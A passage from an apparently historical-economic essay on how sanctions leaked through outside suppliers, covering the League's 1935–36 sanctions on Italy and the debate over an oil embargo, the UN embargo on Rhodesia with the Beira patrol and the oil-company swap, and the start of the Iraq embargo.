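British coal exports to Italy almost stopped, although the League had never banned them. Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936) gives official British figures of 19,098 tons in December 1935, against 420,373 in December 1934. Sales of iron and steel, which the League had not banned either, fell from 1,272 tons to 6. Italy was earning hardly any sterling and could get no British credit. Its government also had good reason to spend what foreign currency it had in countries that still bought from it.

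Britain's total exports to Italy collapsed too. Newspapers printed three different pairs of League figures, each showing a fall of between 92% and 96%. *Effects of Sanctions* (1936), a dispatch on the League Secretariat's report of April 1936, gives a fall from 1,841,700 gold dollars to 82,100. The sanctioning countries' exports to Italy fell by 44% on average, so Britain bore far more than its share of the disruption. The Secretariat concluded that the measures had practically halved Italy's trade.

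Germany became Italy's main source of coal. According to Ristuccia, it delivered about 4.7 million tonnes between November 1935 and June 1936 by Italian figures, or 4.9 million by German ones. This did not make up for the missing British coal. Monthly German deliveries fell from 813,000 tonnes in November to 402,000 in June, and Italy's coal imports from all countries dropped from 13.5 million tonnes in 1935 to 8.7 million in 1936. Germany supplied about two thirds of the 1936 total. Italy covered part of the shortfall from its own mines and from stocks it had begun building up at the start of 1934.

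Austria and Hungary, which had refused to take part, also sold more to Italy. According to the League's returns, Austrian exports to Italy in December and January were about twice their level of a year earlier, and Hungarian exports had climbed to about 950,000 gold dollars. Both countries were too small to replace Britain, but the gains mattered to them, and Hungary's delegate had told the Assembly so.

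The Soviet Union was applying all four measures, and its delegate had told the Assembly that unity of action was the best way to end the war. Its exports to Italy nevertheless rose from about 458,000 gold dollars to 539,000. This need not have broken the sanctions, because oil, coal and grain were all legal to sell. A member could keep all its promises and still profit from the gap left by British traders. The Soviet Union also sat on the committee the League had set up to monitor how members applied the sanctions.

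American firms had even fewer restraints. President Roosevelt had warned them against trading with either side, but the Auckland Star's *League Action* (1935) reported from Washington that exporters of essential materials were ignoring him completely. Officials said they would only compile reports and pass them to the State Department. Shipments of petroleum to Italy in August and September were up 600% on the year before, and the ports of the Gulf of Mexico were busier than they had been for several years. That rise came before the invasion, so Italy was stocking up for the war rather than turning to American firms for trade that the League had blocked. The League's experts noted a further large increase in the months that followed.

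### Life under sanctions in Italy

The Italian government passed much of the cost on to consumers. In early November, before the sanctions took effect, it banned the sale of goat and horse meat on Wednesdays. Mulder describes a harsh austerity programme, along with currency controls and stockpiles of raw materials.

*Assessing the Impact of Economic Sanctions Imposed on Fascist Italy* (Calabretta, 2023), a master's thesis, estimates the damage by comparing changes in Italy's economy with those in similar countries over the same period. Imports and household consumption fell sharply, exports fell less, and industrial production probably suffered too. Calabretta finds no significant effect on prices, unemployment or total output. This method has trouble separating the effects of the sanctions from those of the war, since the two began within seven weeks of each other and a government at war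 would have restricted consumption anyway. The results are at least consistent with a state that protected its war effort by letting household consumption fall.

Mussolini also used the sanctions politically. On 18 December, a month after they began, the Queen led Italian women in giving their gold wedding rings to the state, on what the regime called the Day of Faith. The rings added a little to Italy's reserves and perhaps a good deal to the feeling that the whole country was under siege. According to EBSCO, Italians came to blame their hardships on former allies who had deserted them, although the war itself was costing them much more. The sanctions did weaken Italy's finances, and it had to devalue the lira in October 1936, but by then the war had been over for five months.

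### Why the pressure failed

Increased trade by outside states does not seem to have been the main reason the sanctions failed. The states imposing the sanctions held together throughout the war, and their purchases from Italy fell steeply. Outsiders did more harm earlier, when the committee left the most useful goods off its list partly because outsiders could still supply them. But several governments were also looking for reasons to be lenient.

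Ristuccia blames the failure largely on Britain and France. They wanted to keep both Italy as a partner against Nazi Germany and the League as a threat to Germany, so they looked for a compromise. In December 1935, three weeks after the sanctions began, the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, proposed a settlement that would have given Italy part of Ethiopia. This gave Mussolini good reason to think that the countries leading the sanctions would not hold out. In the end, the League was discredited and Italy allied itself with Hitler. Ristuccia also thinks Britain and France could have persuaded the United States to cooperate, though he offers this as a personal opinion.

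The Suez Canal also stayed open. Italy's troops and supplies reached East Africa through it, and Britain could have closed it without help from the United States, Germany or any other country. The British Admiralty believed that closing the canal would be enough by itself to force Italy to give in. Hoare and Laval ruled this out because it would have come close to an act of war. According to Ristuccia, historians generally think Italy already had enough men and material in place to win whatever the League did short of force, except probably closing the canal.

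The sanctions were gradual by design. Officials in the 1930s believed that a limited embargo would give the aggressor a chance to reconsider, and that governments could add stronger measures later if it did not. They thought they had time because they expected the war to last more than a year. On 6 November a League committee agreed in principle to add oil, coal, iron and steel once such a ban could be made effective, but the League never set a date. Italy had been stockpiling since 1934. Sanctions theorists now recommend imposing strong sanctions at once, because a mild start gives the target time to prepare, as Itskhoki and Ribakova think it gave Russia.

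The plan to exhaust Italy's gold could work only if the war outlasted the reserves, and Mussolini set out to win quickly. He wanted to take Addis Ababa before the summer rains, partly to leave the League no time to extend its sanctions. On 14 November 1935 he dismissed his cautious commander, Emilio De Bono, and six weeks later he authorised De Bono's successor to use poison gas on a vast scale. Italian troops entered the capital on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began. Italy's reserves might have lasted until then even if every country had stopped buying from it in November.

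The coalition broke up only after Ethiopia had lost the war. Britain, the largest country imposing sanctions, announced on 18 June that it would give them up, which left the others with little to gain by continuing. France, Canada, Belgium and several others followed by 22 June, and a group of neutral countries including Sweden, the Netherlands and Switzerland did so on 25 June. The Assembly voted on 4 July to recommend ending the sanctions, by 44 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions, and they lapsed on 15 July.

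Mulder thinks the League's worst mistake, overlooked in the argument over stronger sanctions, was doing so little for Ethiopia itself. The economist John Maynard Keynes said at the time that large-scale financial support would "revolutionise the effectiveness of Ethiopian defence". Mulder attributes Western governments' refusal to their fixation on balanced budgets and their unwillingness to help an African state determine its own future. States outside the sanctions could sell Italy whatever it could pay for, but that trade could not have undone a loan to Ethiopia.

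## Whether an oil embargo would have stopped Italy

The popular explanation for the failure of the League's sanctions is that they left out oil. Italian aircraft, tanks and lorries needed fuel, and most Ethiopian soldiers had nothing heavier than a machine-gun. F. P. Walters wrote in his 1952 history of the League that without oil the Italians "would have had no choice but to retreat". Ristuccia cites the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, in which Mussolini tells Hitler in 1938 that sanctions on minerals would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia "within a week". But Mussolini had reason to exaggerate, since the story made him look daring and the democracies foolish, and he also had a good deal of oil in store.

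### What the League's experts found

In January 1936 the League committee in charge of the sanctions asked experts from eleven countries, mostly oil producers and shipping nations, whether an oil embargo would work. The experts were to give a technical answer without making recommendations. Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs reprints their report of 12 February.

The experts estimated that Italy had bought about 3.8 million tonnes of oil products in 1935 and used about 3.5 million. Adding the difference to Italy's usual stock gave 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes at the end of the year. Including small purchases in January and some shipments still at sea, Italy's supply could last three to three and a half months at its normal rate of consumption. Using more alcohol and benzol in motor fuel might save only 100,000 tonnes a year, about 3% of consumption.

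The United States was the only major source of oil outside the coalition, so the embargo's effect depended on American exports. If every country joined, the embargo would take full effect after three to three and a half months. It would also work if the United States kept selling but held its exports to Italy at their pre-1935 level. If the League acted alone and American firms sold freely, the embargo would only make oil harder for Italy to get and more expensive.

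The experts considered an embargo effective if it kept Italy from meeting most of its oil needs, and did not ask how the shortage would affect the war. The Spectator's *The Oil Sanctions Report*, published two days later, supposed that with American restraint Italy would be "gravely hampered in her prosecution of the war". But the fighting in East Africa used only 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month. If the government had kept its whole stock of 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes for the army, the oil would have lasted from nearly two years to more than three.

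That calculation is too favourable to Italy. Most of the stock was probably fuel oil, which aeroplanes could not use, and the ships supplying the army burned oil too. Even so, an embargo would have hurt Italian factories and motorists long before it stopped the army. Mussolini would then have had to decide whether a war he was winning was worth the damage at home.

### An outsider that keeps to its usual trade

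The experts thought it would make little difference to the embargo whether the United States stopped selling oil to Italy or returned to its usual level of sales, which was low. From 1931 to 1934 it supplied 6.6% of Italy's oil. Italy was buying about 2.5 million tonnes a year, so the American share came to roughly 14,000 tonnes a month. In 1935 Italy was using 290,000 tonnes a month.

The same small share is a poor guide to how much an outsider could supply when it is free to sell more. Measured by normal trade, the coalition's participation share in Italian oil was above 90%. An embargo with that share would do severe damage if the suppliers' goods were hard to replace. But American fuel oil would heat an Italian boiler as well as Romanian fuel oil did, and American exporters had far more to spare than Italy could use. For interchangeable goods, the outsiders' spare capacity matters much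 more than their usual share of the trade.

The 90% figure also overstates how complete the coalition was, because it includes Venezuela, one of the two largest oil exporters. Gilbert, the American consul in Geneva, reported that a draft had mentioned Venezuela's failure to apply the bans on Italian goods and on exports of war materials. The experts removed the sentence after the Venezuelan representative objected.

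League members could also have forbidden their tankers to sail to Italy. Italy's own tankers could carry about half the oil it consumed from the Gulf of Mexico, so it needed about 225,000 gross tons of foreign shipping. Germany had about 90,000 suitable tons, and the United States had 300,000 to 500,000 that were not in use on its own coast. If the owners moved these ships to the Italian route, they could charter the League members' idle tankers to replace them. A ban on tankers would therefore have leaked in much the same way as a ban on oil.

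Four days before the report came out, Gilbert cabled working figures that put Italy's needs at 2 to 2.5 million tonnes of oil a year and its stocks at 500,000. Both are lower than the final figures, but they imply that the oil would have lasted about as long. Gilbert's informant was the Mexican chairman, Gomez, who had campaigned for an embargo and said the British had urged him to. The British were now saying that the figures made an embargo impracticable, and Gomez complained that they had let him down. Gilbert discounted what Latin American delegates told him about the British, since they tended to go beyond their instructions.

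### How much more Italy would have paid

Oil prices in Italy rose well before the League had decided anything. Ristuccia gives the official wholesale index for 17 oil products (1928 = 100), which rose from 85.1 in June 1935 to 102.8 in September and 120.3 in November. That is a rise of 41% in five months, though Ristuccia writes that it was more than 50%, which doesn't match his figures. Part of the rise was due to the government, which took over the import and sale of oil in the second half of October and raised taxes on it to cut consumption and save gold. Ristuccia attributes the earlier 21% rise, from June to September, to the expectation of an embargo.

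There was no oil embargo, as Ristuccia points out, but the economist Charles Kindleberger described one in his account of these prices in *Power and Money* (1970). He wrote that the League applied oil sanctions in 1936 and the big American companies complied at their government's request, but that the price in Italy then rose so high that small firms hired tankers and supplied the Italian army at a large profit. Hansard (1936), the record of the British Parliament, shows that members were still asking the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, about the "proposed" oil sanctions on 6 April, a month before Addis Ababa fell.

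Kindleberger was right that a high price would have tempted sellers. Italy's trade minister, Felice Guarneri, claimed in his memoirs that all the large oil companies in Italy had promised to keep delivering on normal payment terms even under an embargo. Ristuccia suspects that Guarneri was too optimistic about the terms, but expects that any premium Italy paid would have been brief, because each American firm it attracted would have helped to bring it down.

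Italy could probably have afforded even a lasting premium on oil. If it had paid an extra 100 lire a tonne, which Ristuccia regards as an excessive premium for coal, 3.5 million tonnes of oil would have cost another 350 million lire a year. That would have drained Italy's gold reserves about a sixth faster than they were already falling. Oil cost more than coal, so the true premium might have been larger. The experts did not address this question, although draining Italy's gold was the main purpose of the sanctions already in force.

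### Coal

In a 1997 working paper, Ristuccia examines what would have happened if the League had banned coal and crude oil sales to Italy from November 1935 to June 1936. He chooses assumptions that favour the League. Every country except Germany and the United States joins the ban, Germany sells Italy no more coal than it actually did in those months, and the United States sells Italy no more oil than in peacetime.

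For coal, he starts with Italy's 1935 consumption of about 13.5 million tonnes and adds 5% for growth. Most heating was needed between November and March, so he assigns 77.6% of the year's demand to the eight months of sanctions. That comes to 11.0 million tonnes, 6.4 million for industry and transport and 4.7 million for everyone else. To meet it, the state railways had 2.9 million tonnes in stock, Italian mines would produce about 1 million and Germany would deliver 4.7 million. This supply of 8.6 million tonnes leaves a shortfall of 2.4 million, or 22% of demand.

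If every user had lost 22%, the economy would have collapsed, but a government can choose which users to cut. Supplying industry in full would have left the other users 2.2 million tonnes, less than half of what they wanted. Ristuccia thinks this was too much to ask "even for a dictatorship" and assumes that the regime could cut their consumption by a third. Italy would then still have been 0.9 million tonnes short.

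A 15% cut in textiles, construction and building materials would have saved 0.3 million tonnes. Mussolini's August 1935 ban on new buildings, meant to limit imports of raw materials, probably saved about a million. Factories also held stocks that the calculation leaves out, which Guarneri thought would last six months. If all this had fallen short, Italy could have bought the missing 0.9 million tonnes from Germany at a premium of at most 90 million lire. Ristuccia concludes that Italy could have held out until about November 1936, and that by then rerouting through third countries would have made the embargo useless.

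A coal embargo would have depended on Germany, because without German coal Italy would have had only 3.9 million tonnes, well short of what its industry alone required. Holding Germany to its existing sales would not have helped the League, since those sales were already enough to keep Italian industry running. But a US promise to hold oil sales to their level in the early 1930s would have cut Italy off from nearly all the oil it used.

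### Crude oil

Ristuccia estimates how much crude oil Italy would have wanted to import. He fits an equation to monthly data from 1930 to 1935. It relates crude imports per unit of industrial output to the price of oil relative to wages, the price of other imports, the amount of industrial equipment, the season and the political tension of late 1935. He assumes that shipments already under way and two months' stocks would have kept industry supplied until March 1936. He then uses the equation to predict demand for the next four months, first at the prices of the time and then with the price of crude doubled relative to wages, a change the regime could have made by decree.

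| Month in 1936 | Predicted demand (tonnes) | With the relative price doubled (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| March | 22,940 | 11,255 |
| April | 8,400 | 5,109 |
| May | 31,656 | 23,104 |
| June | 0 | 0 |

Ristuccia compares this with an American supply of 11,415 tonnes a month, the most the United States had shipped in any month since January 1929. That supply covers about 72% of the average demand in the first column. He assumes that output falls in proportion, so industrial production drops by 28%. If the price doubles, American supply exceeds total demand over the four months, and only May is short. But if the United States had kept to its 1930–35 average of about 2,000 tonnes a month, production would have fallen by 80%. An American promise to sell Italy its peacetime supply could therefore have done little harm or ruined Italian industry, depending on which months counted as peacetime.

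The monthly predictions are hard to believe. Predicted demand almost quadruples from April to May and then falls to zero in June, although a working industry would still need oil. The equation predicts the change from one month to the next, so an error in one month carries over into later months. Leaving out June lowers the share of demand covered by American supply from 72% to 54%, or from more than 100% to 87% if the price doubles.

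The supply figure is just as unreliable. Italian customs recorded American crude in only one month between July 1934 and June 1935, so supplying 11,415 tonnes a month would have required that delivery to be repeated every month.

Crude was also a small part of Italy's oil. Customs recorded 220,000 tonnes of crude imports in 1935, an undercount, against total oil purchases of 3.8 million tonnes. Italy had little refining capacity and bought most of its oil already refined. If the League had banned only crude, Italians could have bought more refined products from the same suppliers, so factories would probably not have cut output in proportion to the lost crude. Ristuccia left refined products out of his analysis because he would have had to guess how much the refineries could expand, and he said the question needed more research.

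### A different answer in 2000

*The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000) changed the conclusion about oil in the working paper it was based on. The working paper had held that an oil embargo would fail unless the United States took an active part. According to the published article's abstract, the League could have succeeded with much less American help if it had banned fuel oil and oil residues as well as crude, and if the United States had only kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. The conclusion about coal did not change.

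The import figures in the working paper may explain why the wider embargo does better. In the one month when American crude arrived, it made up 59% of Italy's crude imports, so a generous reading of "peacetime" would have left Italy with much of the crude it needed. In the year to June 1935, however, the American share of Italy's fuel oil never rose above 19% in any month, and its share of residues never rose above 9%. Even if the United States had matched its best month, it could not have replaced the fuel oil and residues that League members sold. But it supplied between 59% and 90% of Italy's lubricants each month, so Italy could have kept its machines oiled under any peacetime limit.

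Unlike the first version, the revised answer matches the experts' second finding. It also makes the embargo depend on the United States limiting its sales.

### Whether American exports would have stayed down

During the war American firms increased their oil deliveries to Italy, which were still legal. *Reassessing the topic of oil sanctions in the Second Italo-Abyssinian War, 1935–1936* (Indra, 2024), a student thesis, reproduces import figures that the historian Bruce Strang published in 2008. American deliveries rose from about 10,600 tonnes a month between January and September 1935 to about 52,400 a month between October and December. The later figure comes from counting tankers in Italian ports, because Italy had stopped publishing its trade statistics. Romania was applying every sanction, but the sanctions did not cover oil, and it increased its deliveries by even more, from about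 78,500 tonnes a month to 129,900.

Strang's *Collective failure* (2024) also reports a fivefold rise in American shipments, and notes that American neutrality law gave President Roosevelt no power to impose an embargo. Strang thinks an oil embargo could have worked faster than the ban on Italian goods, which needed about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency, but that American firms would have defeated it. Indra, following Strang's earlier article, objects to Ristuccia's revised conclusion on the same ground, arguing that Washington could not hold oil companies to a peacetime limit. This objection concerns American law and politics, not the figures on Italy's need for oil.

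Oil companies could in principle have withheld oil from Italy without a law requiring it. American and Anglo-Dutch firms had informally cut off Japan during its aggression in Manchuria, but they had their own quarrel with the Japanese government. When diplomats discussed using the same method on other countries without oil, the companies said it would not work on Italy, which could buy from Romania. The League's experts would make a similar argument about American oil. But Romania's foreign minister, Nicolae Titulescu, was eager for an embargo by January 1936, according to a telegram from Eden that Indra cites. The Soviet Union also offered its full support.

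The British cabinet had agreed in December to join an oil embargo if all the other oil-producing League members did. In February, after the experts had reported, it still told Eden to press for an early embargo. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, feared that a refusal would wreck the government's standing with voters who supported the League. Eden proposed the embargo on 2 March, but France would not support it for fear of pushing Italy towards Germany. Ristuccia also describes fierce opposition inside the British cabinet, and Strang mentions the fear that Italy would attack League members. By 19 March the British had given up.

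An embargo that began in early March would have taken full effect in June, weeks after Italian troops entered Addis Ababa. If the League had included oil in the sanctions that began on 18 November, Italy would have run short around the end of February. The army would still have needed fuel for a little over two months, perhaps 70,000 tonnes at the higher estimate, and a government that expected the shortage could have kept that much in reserve.

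## The United Nations' sanctions on Rhodesia, 1965–79

The League of Nations never imposed its proposed oil embargo on Italy. Thirty years later, Britain and the United Nations imposed one on Rhodesia, a landlocked country with no oil of its own. Within ten months, Rhodesia was importing more oil than it needed under rationing.

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony governed by a white minority of about 220,000 people. Britain would not grant it independence without guarantees of progress towards majority rule, so on 11 November 1965 Rhodesia's prime minister, Ian Smith, declared independence to keep the black majority out of power. Although his government had not invaded anyone, the case is relevant to leakage because every member of the United Nations eventually had a legal duty to join the embargo, and two neighbours undid much of it by refusing.

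### From a request to an order

The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, ruled out force. He froze Rhodesian assets in Britain, stopped British purchases of Rhodesian tobacco and, in December 1965, banned oil sales. On 20 November 1965 the Security Council asked, but did not require, all states to break off economic relations with Rhodesia. In December 1966 it ordered members to stop buying Rhodesia's main exports and to stop selling it oil, arms and vehicles. In May 1968 it extended the order to almost all trade.

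Rhodesia looked vulnerable to sanctions. According to Mlambo (2005), in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia*, exports were worth about 40% of national income, tobacco made up 30% of them, and Britain and Zambia together bought nearly half. In January 1966 Wilson predicted that sanctions might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months". Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, notes that he was counting on South Africa and Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony, to respect the sanctions. British intelligence had advised the previous October that even a full trade embargo would not cripple Rhodesia.

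Smith's government had also had a year's warning. It waited until farmers had sold the 1965 tobacco crop, stocked up on petrol and moved more than half of its foreign reserves out of Britain's reach. After the break it defaulted on more than £160 million of loans that Britain had made or guaranteed. Rhodesia's interest and other financial payments to Britain had been larger than those it received, so the financial sanctions saved it money at first.

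### The patrol off Beira

Rhodesia's crude oil normally came by tanker to Beira, in Mozambique, and then through a pipeline to the country's only refinery, at Umtali. The British embargo closed the refinery at the end of 1965. In early April 1966 a Greek tanker, the *Joanna V*, sailed into Beira in view of a British frigate, which did not stop it because Greece had refused to let the Royal Navy divert the ship. Four days later the Security Council authorised Britain to stop such tankers by force. Britain had drafted the resolution to cover only Beira because it did not want a wider debate that might lead to a confrontation with South Africa.

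The navy patrolled off Beira until June 1975, and no oil reached Rhodesia through the pipeline. But oil came by road from South Africa and by rail from Lourenço Marques (now Maputo), Mozambique's other large port. In September 1966, as Mobley reports, a British minister put the leak at 220,000 gallons a day, more than the 200,000 Rhodesia needed under strict rationing.

The patrol did make the oil more expensive. The defence secretary, Denis Healey, told Parliament that importing refined products over long distances was a significant drain on Rhodesia's foreign currency (Hansard, 1967). The patrol also tied up six frigates to keep two on station. Covering Lourenço Marques as well would have taken about fifteen, and blockading every port in Mozambique and South Africa would have taken seven aircraft carriers and at least sixty frigates, more than the navy had.

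Britain also considered limiting oil shipments to Lourenço Marques to the amount the port's ordinary customers used, much like the peacetime limit that might have made an oil embargo on Italy work. The foreign secretary, David Owen, explained in Hansard (1978) why ministers gave up the idea in 1967 and again in 1968. The port supplied Botswana, Swaziland and part of South Africa, and ministers thought it impossible to tell which oil would travel on to Rhodesia. Other countries' oil companies would not have joined in. A lower limit would have caused shortages in South Africa, and successive governments had decided that Britain would not enter an economic confrontation with South Africa on its own.

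Even closing both Mozambican ports would probably not have cut off Rhodesia's oil, because Rhodesia needed so little compared with South Africa. Owen thought South Africa could have met that need from the 4% or so of its oil that it made from coal, supplemented by its reserves.

### British oil companies and the swap

British companies were among those supplying the oil. In 1977 Owen set up an inquiry under the lawyer Thomas Bingham, which reported the following year. In an extract published by The Insider, a Zimbabwean publication, Owen describes an arrangement that British-owned Shell and BP made with the French company Total in 1967. Total supplied Rhodesia, and Shell and BP compensated Total in South Africa. This took a British-registered company, Shell Mozambique, out of the supply chain but did not reduce Rhodesia's supply.

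The companies explained the swap in 1968 to the British government, which did not consider prosecuting them. In *1978 Speech on Rhodesia* (Wilson, 1978), the former prime minister recalled saying that President de Gaulle was to blame because he appeared to connive at the shipments. That was an easy conclusion to reach because a French company was making the deliveries.

The swap lapsed in 1971, and the British companies' subsidiaries apparently went back to supplying Rhodesia directly. According to Hansard, the companies' London offices did not find out until 1974, and they did not tell the government then. In 1976 South Africa's state oil company took over the supplies and compensated the Shell and BP subsidiaries with a larger share of part of the South African market, based on how much they had been sending to Rhodesia. The subsidiaries therefore still benefited from the trade after they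 had stopped supplying Rhodesia. Owen learned of this only from the Bingham report, after both companies had assured him that their subsidiaries were not involved.

He argued that a British withdrawal would have changed little, since other companies were ready to fill the gap. In 1970 the American company Esso offered to supply the whole Rhodesian market at heavily discounted prices. Rhodesia turned it down, probably because several suppliers were safer than one. At least at that point, sellers were competing to supply Rhodesia despite the worldwide embargo.

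Governments also had trouble applying sanctions to companies incorporated in South Africa. Staats (1977), the head of the US Congress's audit office, explains in *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia* that South African policy required companies to sell to any willing buyer and banned them from restricting where their goods ended up. South African secrecy law also stopped them from disclosing where the goods went. When Mobil, another American company, asked where its oil was going, officials warned that it could be accused of espionage.

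### Tobacco, asbestos and chrome

Rhodesian exports leaked mostly through false papers. The United Nations estimated them at $600 million in 1974, but countries reported importing only $64 million from Rhodesia. About $250 million went to South Africa and the small states in its customs union. Nearly $290 million seems to have reached the rest of the world falsely declared as the produce of Rhodesia's neighbours.

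The UN sanctions committee tried to trace individual goods by comparing the imports countries reported from Rhodesia's neighbours with what those neighbours could have exported themselves. The table, taken from the figures in Staats, gives the committee's estimates of the total Rhodesian tonnage and the amounts countries admitted to buying directly from Rhodesia.

| Thousand tonnes | Tobacco, direct | Tobacco, total | Asbestos, direct | Asbestos, total |
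|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 114.6 | 126.7 |
| 1966 | 36.7 | 48.0 | 53.7 | 88.6 |
| 1970 | 1.2 | 32.8 | 0.2 | 120.9 |
| 1973 | 1.0 | 39.5 | 0.8 | 150.2 |
| 1974 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 1.7 | 246.6 |

Asbestos had recovered by 1970, but tobacco never did. One likely reason is that South Africa mined a great deal of asbestos, so Rhodesian asbestos was easy to hide among its exports. A CIA analysis sent to the White House in 1977 lists chrome, copper, gold, meat and sugar, but not tobacco, as other goods South Africa produced in quantity (Turner, *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter*). The asbestos figure for 1974 is suspiciously high, though, and because the committee worked by subtraction, any error in the trade statistics would end up in its estimate of Rhodesian asbestos.

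Chrome ore was even easier to disguise. The CIA described how a ship could load from two conveyor belts at once, one carrying Rhodesian ore and the other South African. Once a smelter had turned the ore into ferrochrome, an alloy used in steelmaking, nobody could tell where it had come from. South African officials were apparently willing to sign false certificates of origin.

The United States imported Rhodesian minerals openly. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which allowed imports of strategic minerals from Rhodesia despite the Security Council's orders. Its supporters argued that the United States would otherwise depend on the Soviet Union for chrome. Mlambo writes that the Soviet Union was itself buying Rhodesian chrome through Mozambique. American firms imported about $150 million of Rhodesian minerals between January 1972 and October 1976, about 5% of Rhodesia's exports,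 and Congress ended the exemption in March 1977. The disguised trade was far larger, but because the United States was a permanent member of the Security Council, its open breach made it awkward to criticize other countries' violations.

Few violators risked serious punishment. Britain prosecuted 34 of its companies between 1965 and 1978. The CIA reported only two prosecutions outside Britain, both in West Germany. That must be an undercount, because Staats lists several American convictions. In one case, two firms that had planned to build a $50 million fertiliser plant in Rhodesia were fined a total of $125,000. The US Treasury office responsible for Rhodesian imports and payments had three investigators.

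### What the intermediaries cost

Rhodesia's exports fell by 39% in 1966, and in 1968 they were still worth little more than half their 1965 value, but by then national output had passed its 1965 level. Output grew by about 7% a year until 1974, according to the analysis that Turner forwarded. After 1975 it shrank, and by 1978 it had fallen by more than 12% and income per head by about 20%.

Rhodesia got around the sanctions by trading through middlemen, which meant selling its exports for less and paying more for its imports. Suppose middlemen took 10% off the price of its exports and added 10% to the price of its imports. Exports that used to pay for £100 of imports would bring in £90, which would buy about £82 worth at the old prices. With exports at 40% of national income, the loss would be about 7% of income every year. An economy growing by 7% a year makes that up in twelve months,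 so people may hardly notice, but the loss hurts much more in a shrinking economy.

The real margins are unknown, but the economists Hufbauer and Schott put the cost of sanctions to Rhodesia at $130 million a year. That is more than a fifth of what the country exported in 1974, though Mlambo quotes the figure as evidence that the damage was slight. The same estimate has two poor neighbours, Zambia and Mozambique, together losing about $100 million a year.

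Other costs took longer to appear. Rhodesia could not easily borrow abroad or buy new machinery. By the mid-1970s its old machines were wearing out and spare parts were hard to find. After oil prices rose in 1973, it had to pay the higher world price plus the middlemen's mark-ups.

### Did the sanctions work?

Early studies were highly critical of the sanctions. After twenty months, Hawkins (1967) concluded in *The Rhodesian economy under sanctions* that they had failed and that the worst was over for Rhodesia's economy. The sociologist Johan Galtung argued the same year that sanctions can rally people behind their government and create new elites who profit from isolation. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) compared the blockade to a war or a depression, which can help a poor country develop by loosening its ties to richer ones. As late as 1976, Strack wrote in *The Influence of Transnational Actors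 on the Enforcement of Sanctions Against Rhodesia* that Rhodesia had prospered.

Local manufacturing output rose by 88% between 1965 and 1975, and the government licensed imports only of goods that local firms could not make. But a quarter of industrial capacity was idle in 1965, so some of this growth came from putting idle factories back to work, which could not be repeated. Strack's verdict appeared just as the boom was ending.

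William Minter and Elizabeth Schmidt made the opposite case in a 1988 article, "When Sanctions Worked", which Mlambo largely follows. They argue that Rhodesia had run out of easy ways to replace imports by the mid-1970s, and that sanctions then weakened its ability to pay for the war against the guerrillas, while poverty and unemployment won the guerrillas support. Mlambo adds that the sanctions were meant to bring majority rule, which the government eventually accepted. This outcome proves little by itself, since other pressures could have produced it.

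Eddie Cross, a Rhodesian official, estimated that income per head would have been 42% higher in 1979 without sanctions. That is probably much too high, because income per head would have had to grow about 2.5 percentage points faster every year for fourteen years, in an economy that already grew by 7% a year for half of that time.

The war is the strongest rival to sanctions as an explanation for Rhodesia's concession. Guerrilla raids were easy to contain until December 1972, when a better prepared campaign began in the north-east. Defence spending rose from 20 million Rhodesian dollars in 1971–72 to 142 million in 1977–78, and the army took men away from farms and factories. By 1979 more than 90% of the country was under martial law. The CIA blamed the economic slump mainly on the world recession and the war. Rhodesia had made no comparable concession during the first decade of sanctions.

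Mozambique's independence in June 1975 made both the war and the sanctions harder for Rhodesia to bear. Guerrillas could now cross the long eastern border. In March 1976 the new government closed that border to Rhodesian trains, carrying out the UN sanctions that Portugal had ignored. Zambia's border had been closed since 1973, so almost all of Rhodesia's trade now had to pass through South Africa.

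South Africa had kept Rhodesia supplied partly because it feared that a successful embargo would encourage another against South Africa. As the last open route, however, it could ask for political concessions as well as money. Mlambo says that South Africa eventually imposed its own sanctions to push Smith into negotiating, and considers them decisive in the end. It can't have cut Rhodesia off completely, because Owen told Parliament in November 1978 that South Africa was still supplying Rhodesia's oil. A threat to slow deliveries may have been enough to make Smith negotiate.

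Even without sanctions, landlocked Rhodesia would have depended heavily on South Africa once Mozambique and Zambia had closed their borders. The sanctions added to that dependence by making other countries' firms trade through South African middlemen. They also gave Britain something to offer, since it could lift them in return for a settlement. The sanctions probably led to earlier talks at Lancaster House in London, but they seem unlikely to have produced majority rule in 1979 without the war.

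Owen thought the leakage had helped to cause the war. Many members of Parliament had hoped in 1965 that sanctions would bring majority rule peacefully, and he told them that the failure of sanctions had driven Rhodesia's Africans to take up arms.

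## The near-complete embargo of Iraq, 1990–2003

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the United Nations Security Council ordered all states to stop trading with it. All of Iraq's major trading partners complied. No neighbour openly helped Iraq in the way that South Africa and Portugal had helped Rhodesia keep trading by refusing to join the embargo against it. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, judges that no sanctions in modern history had attracted so much cooperation. He estimates that they cost Iraq roughly half of its pre-war national product, far more damage than any other sanctions of the century had caused.

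Iraq was unusually easy to seal off because its economy depended on oil and it had few ways to export it. Most of the oil crossed Turkey or Saudi Arabia by pipeline, and both governments shut their pipelines in August 1990. A third pipeline, through Syria, had closed in the early 1980s. That left tankers in the Persian Gulf, and on 25 August the Security Council authorised navies to stop them. Iraq's coast is so short that a multinational force could watch all of it, whereas the British patrol off Beira could not watch the whole coast of southern Africa. "Containing Iraq" (Lopez and Cortright 2004) reports that the force searched more than 12,000 ships in ten years.

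*The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005), the report of an independent inquiry led by the former American central banker Paul Volcker, estimates how much oil Iraq could have smuggled. The inquiry started with Iraq's oil production and subtracted what Iraq used, sold legally or pumped back into the ground. The remainder averaged about 30 million barrels a year from 1992 to 1995. That was about 3% of the nearly one billion barrels a year Iraq could have exported at its pre-war peak production of around three million barrels a day. In the same years Iraq pumped about 240 million barrels a year of crude and fuel oil back into the ground because it lacked buyers.

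### Paying the neighbours

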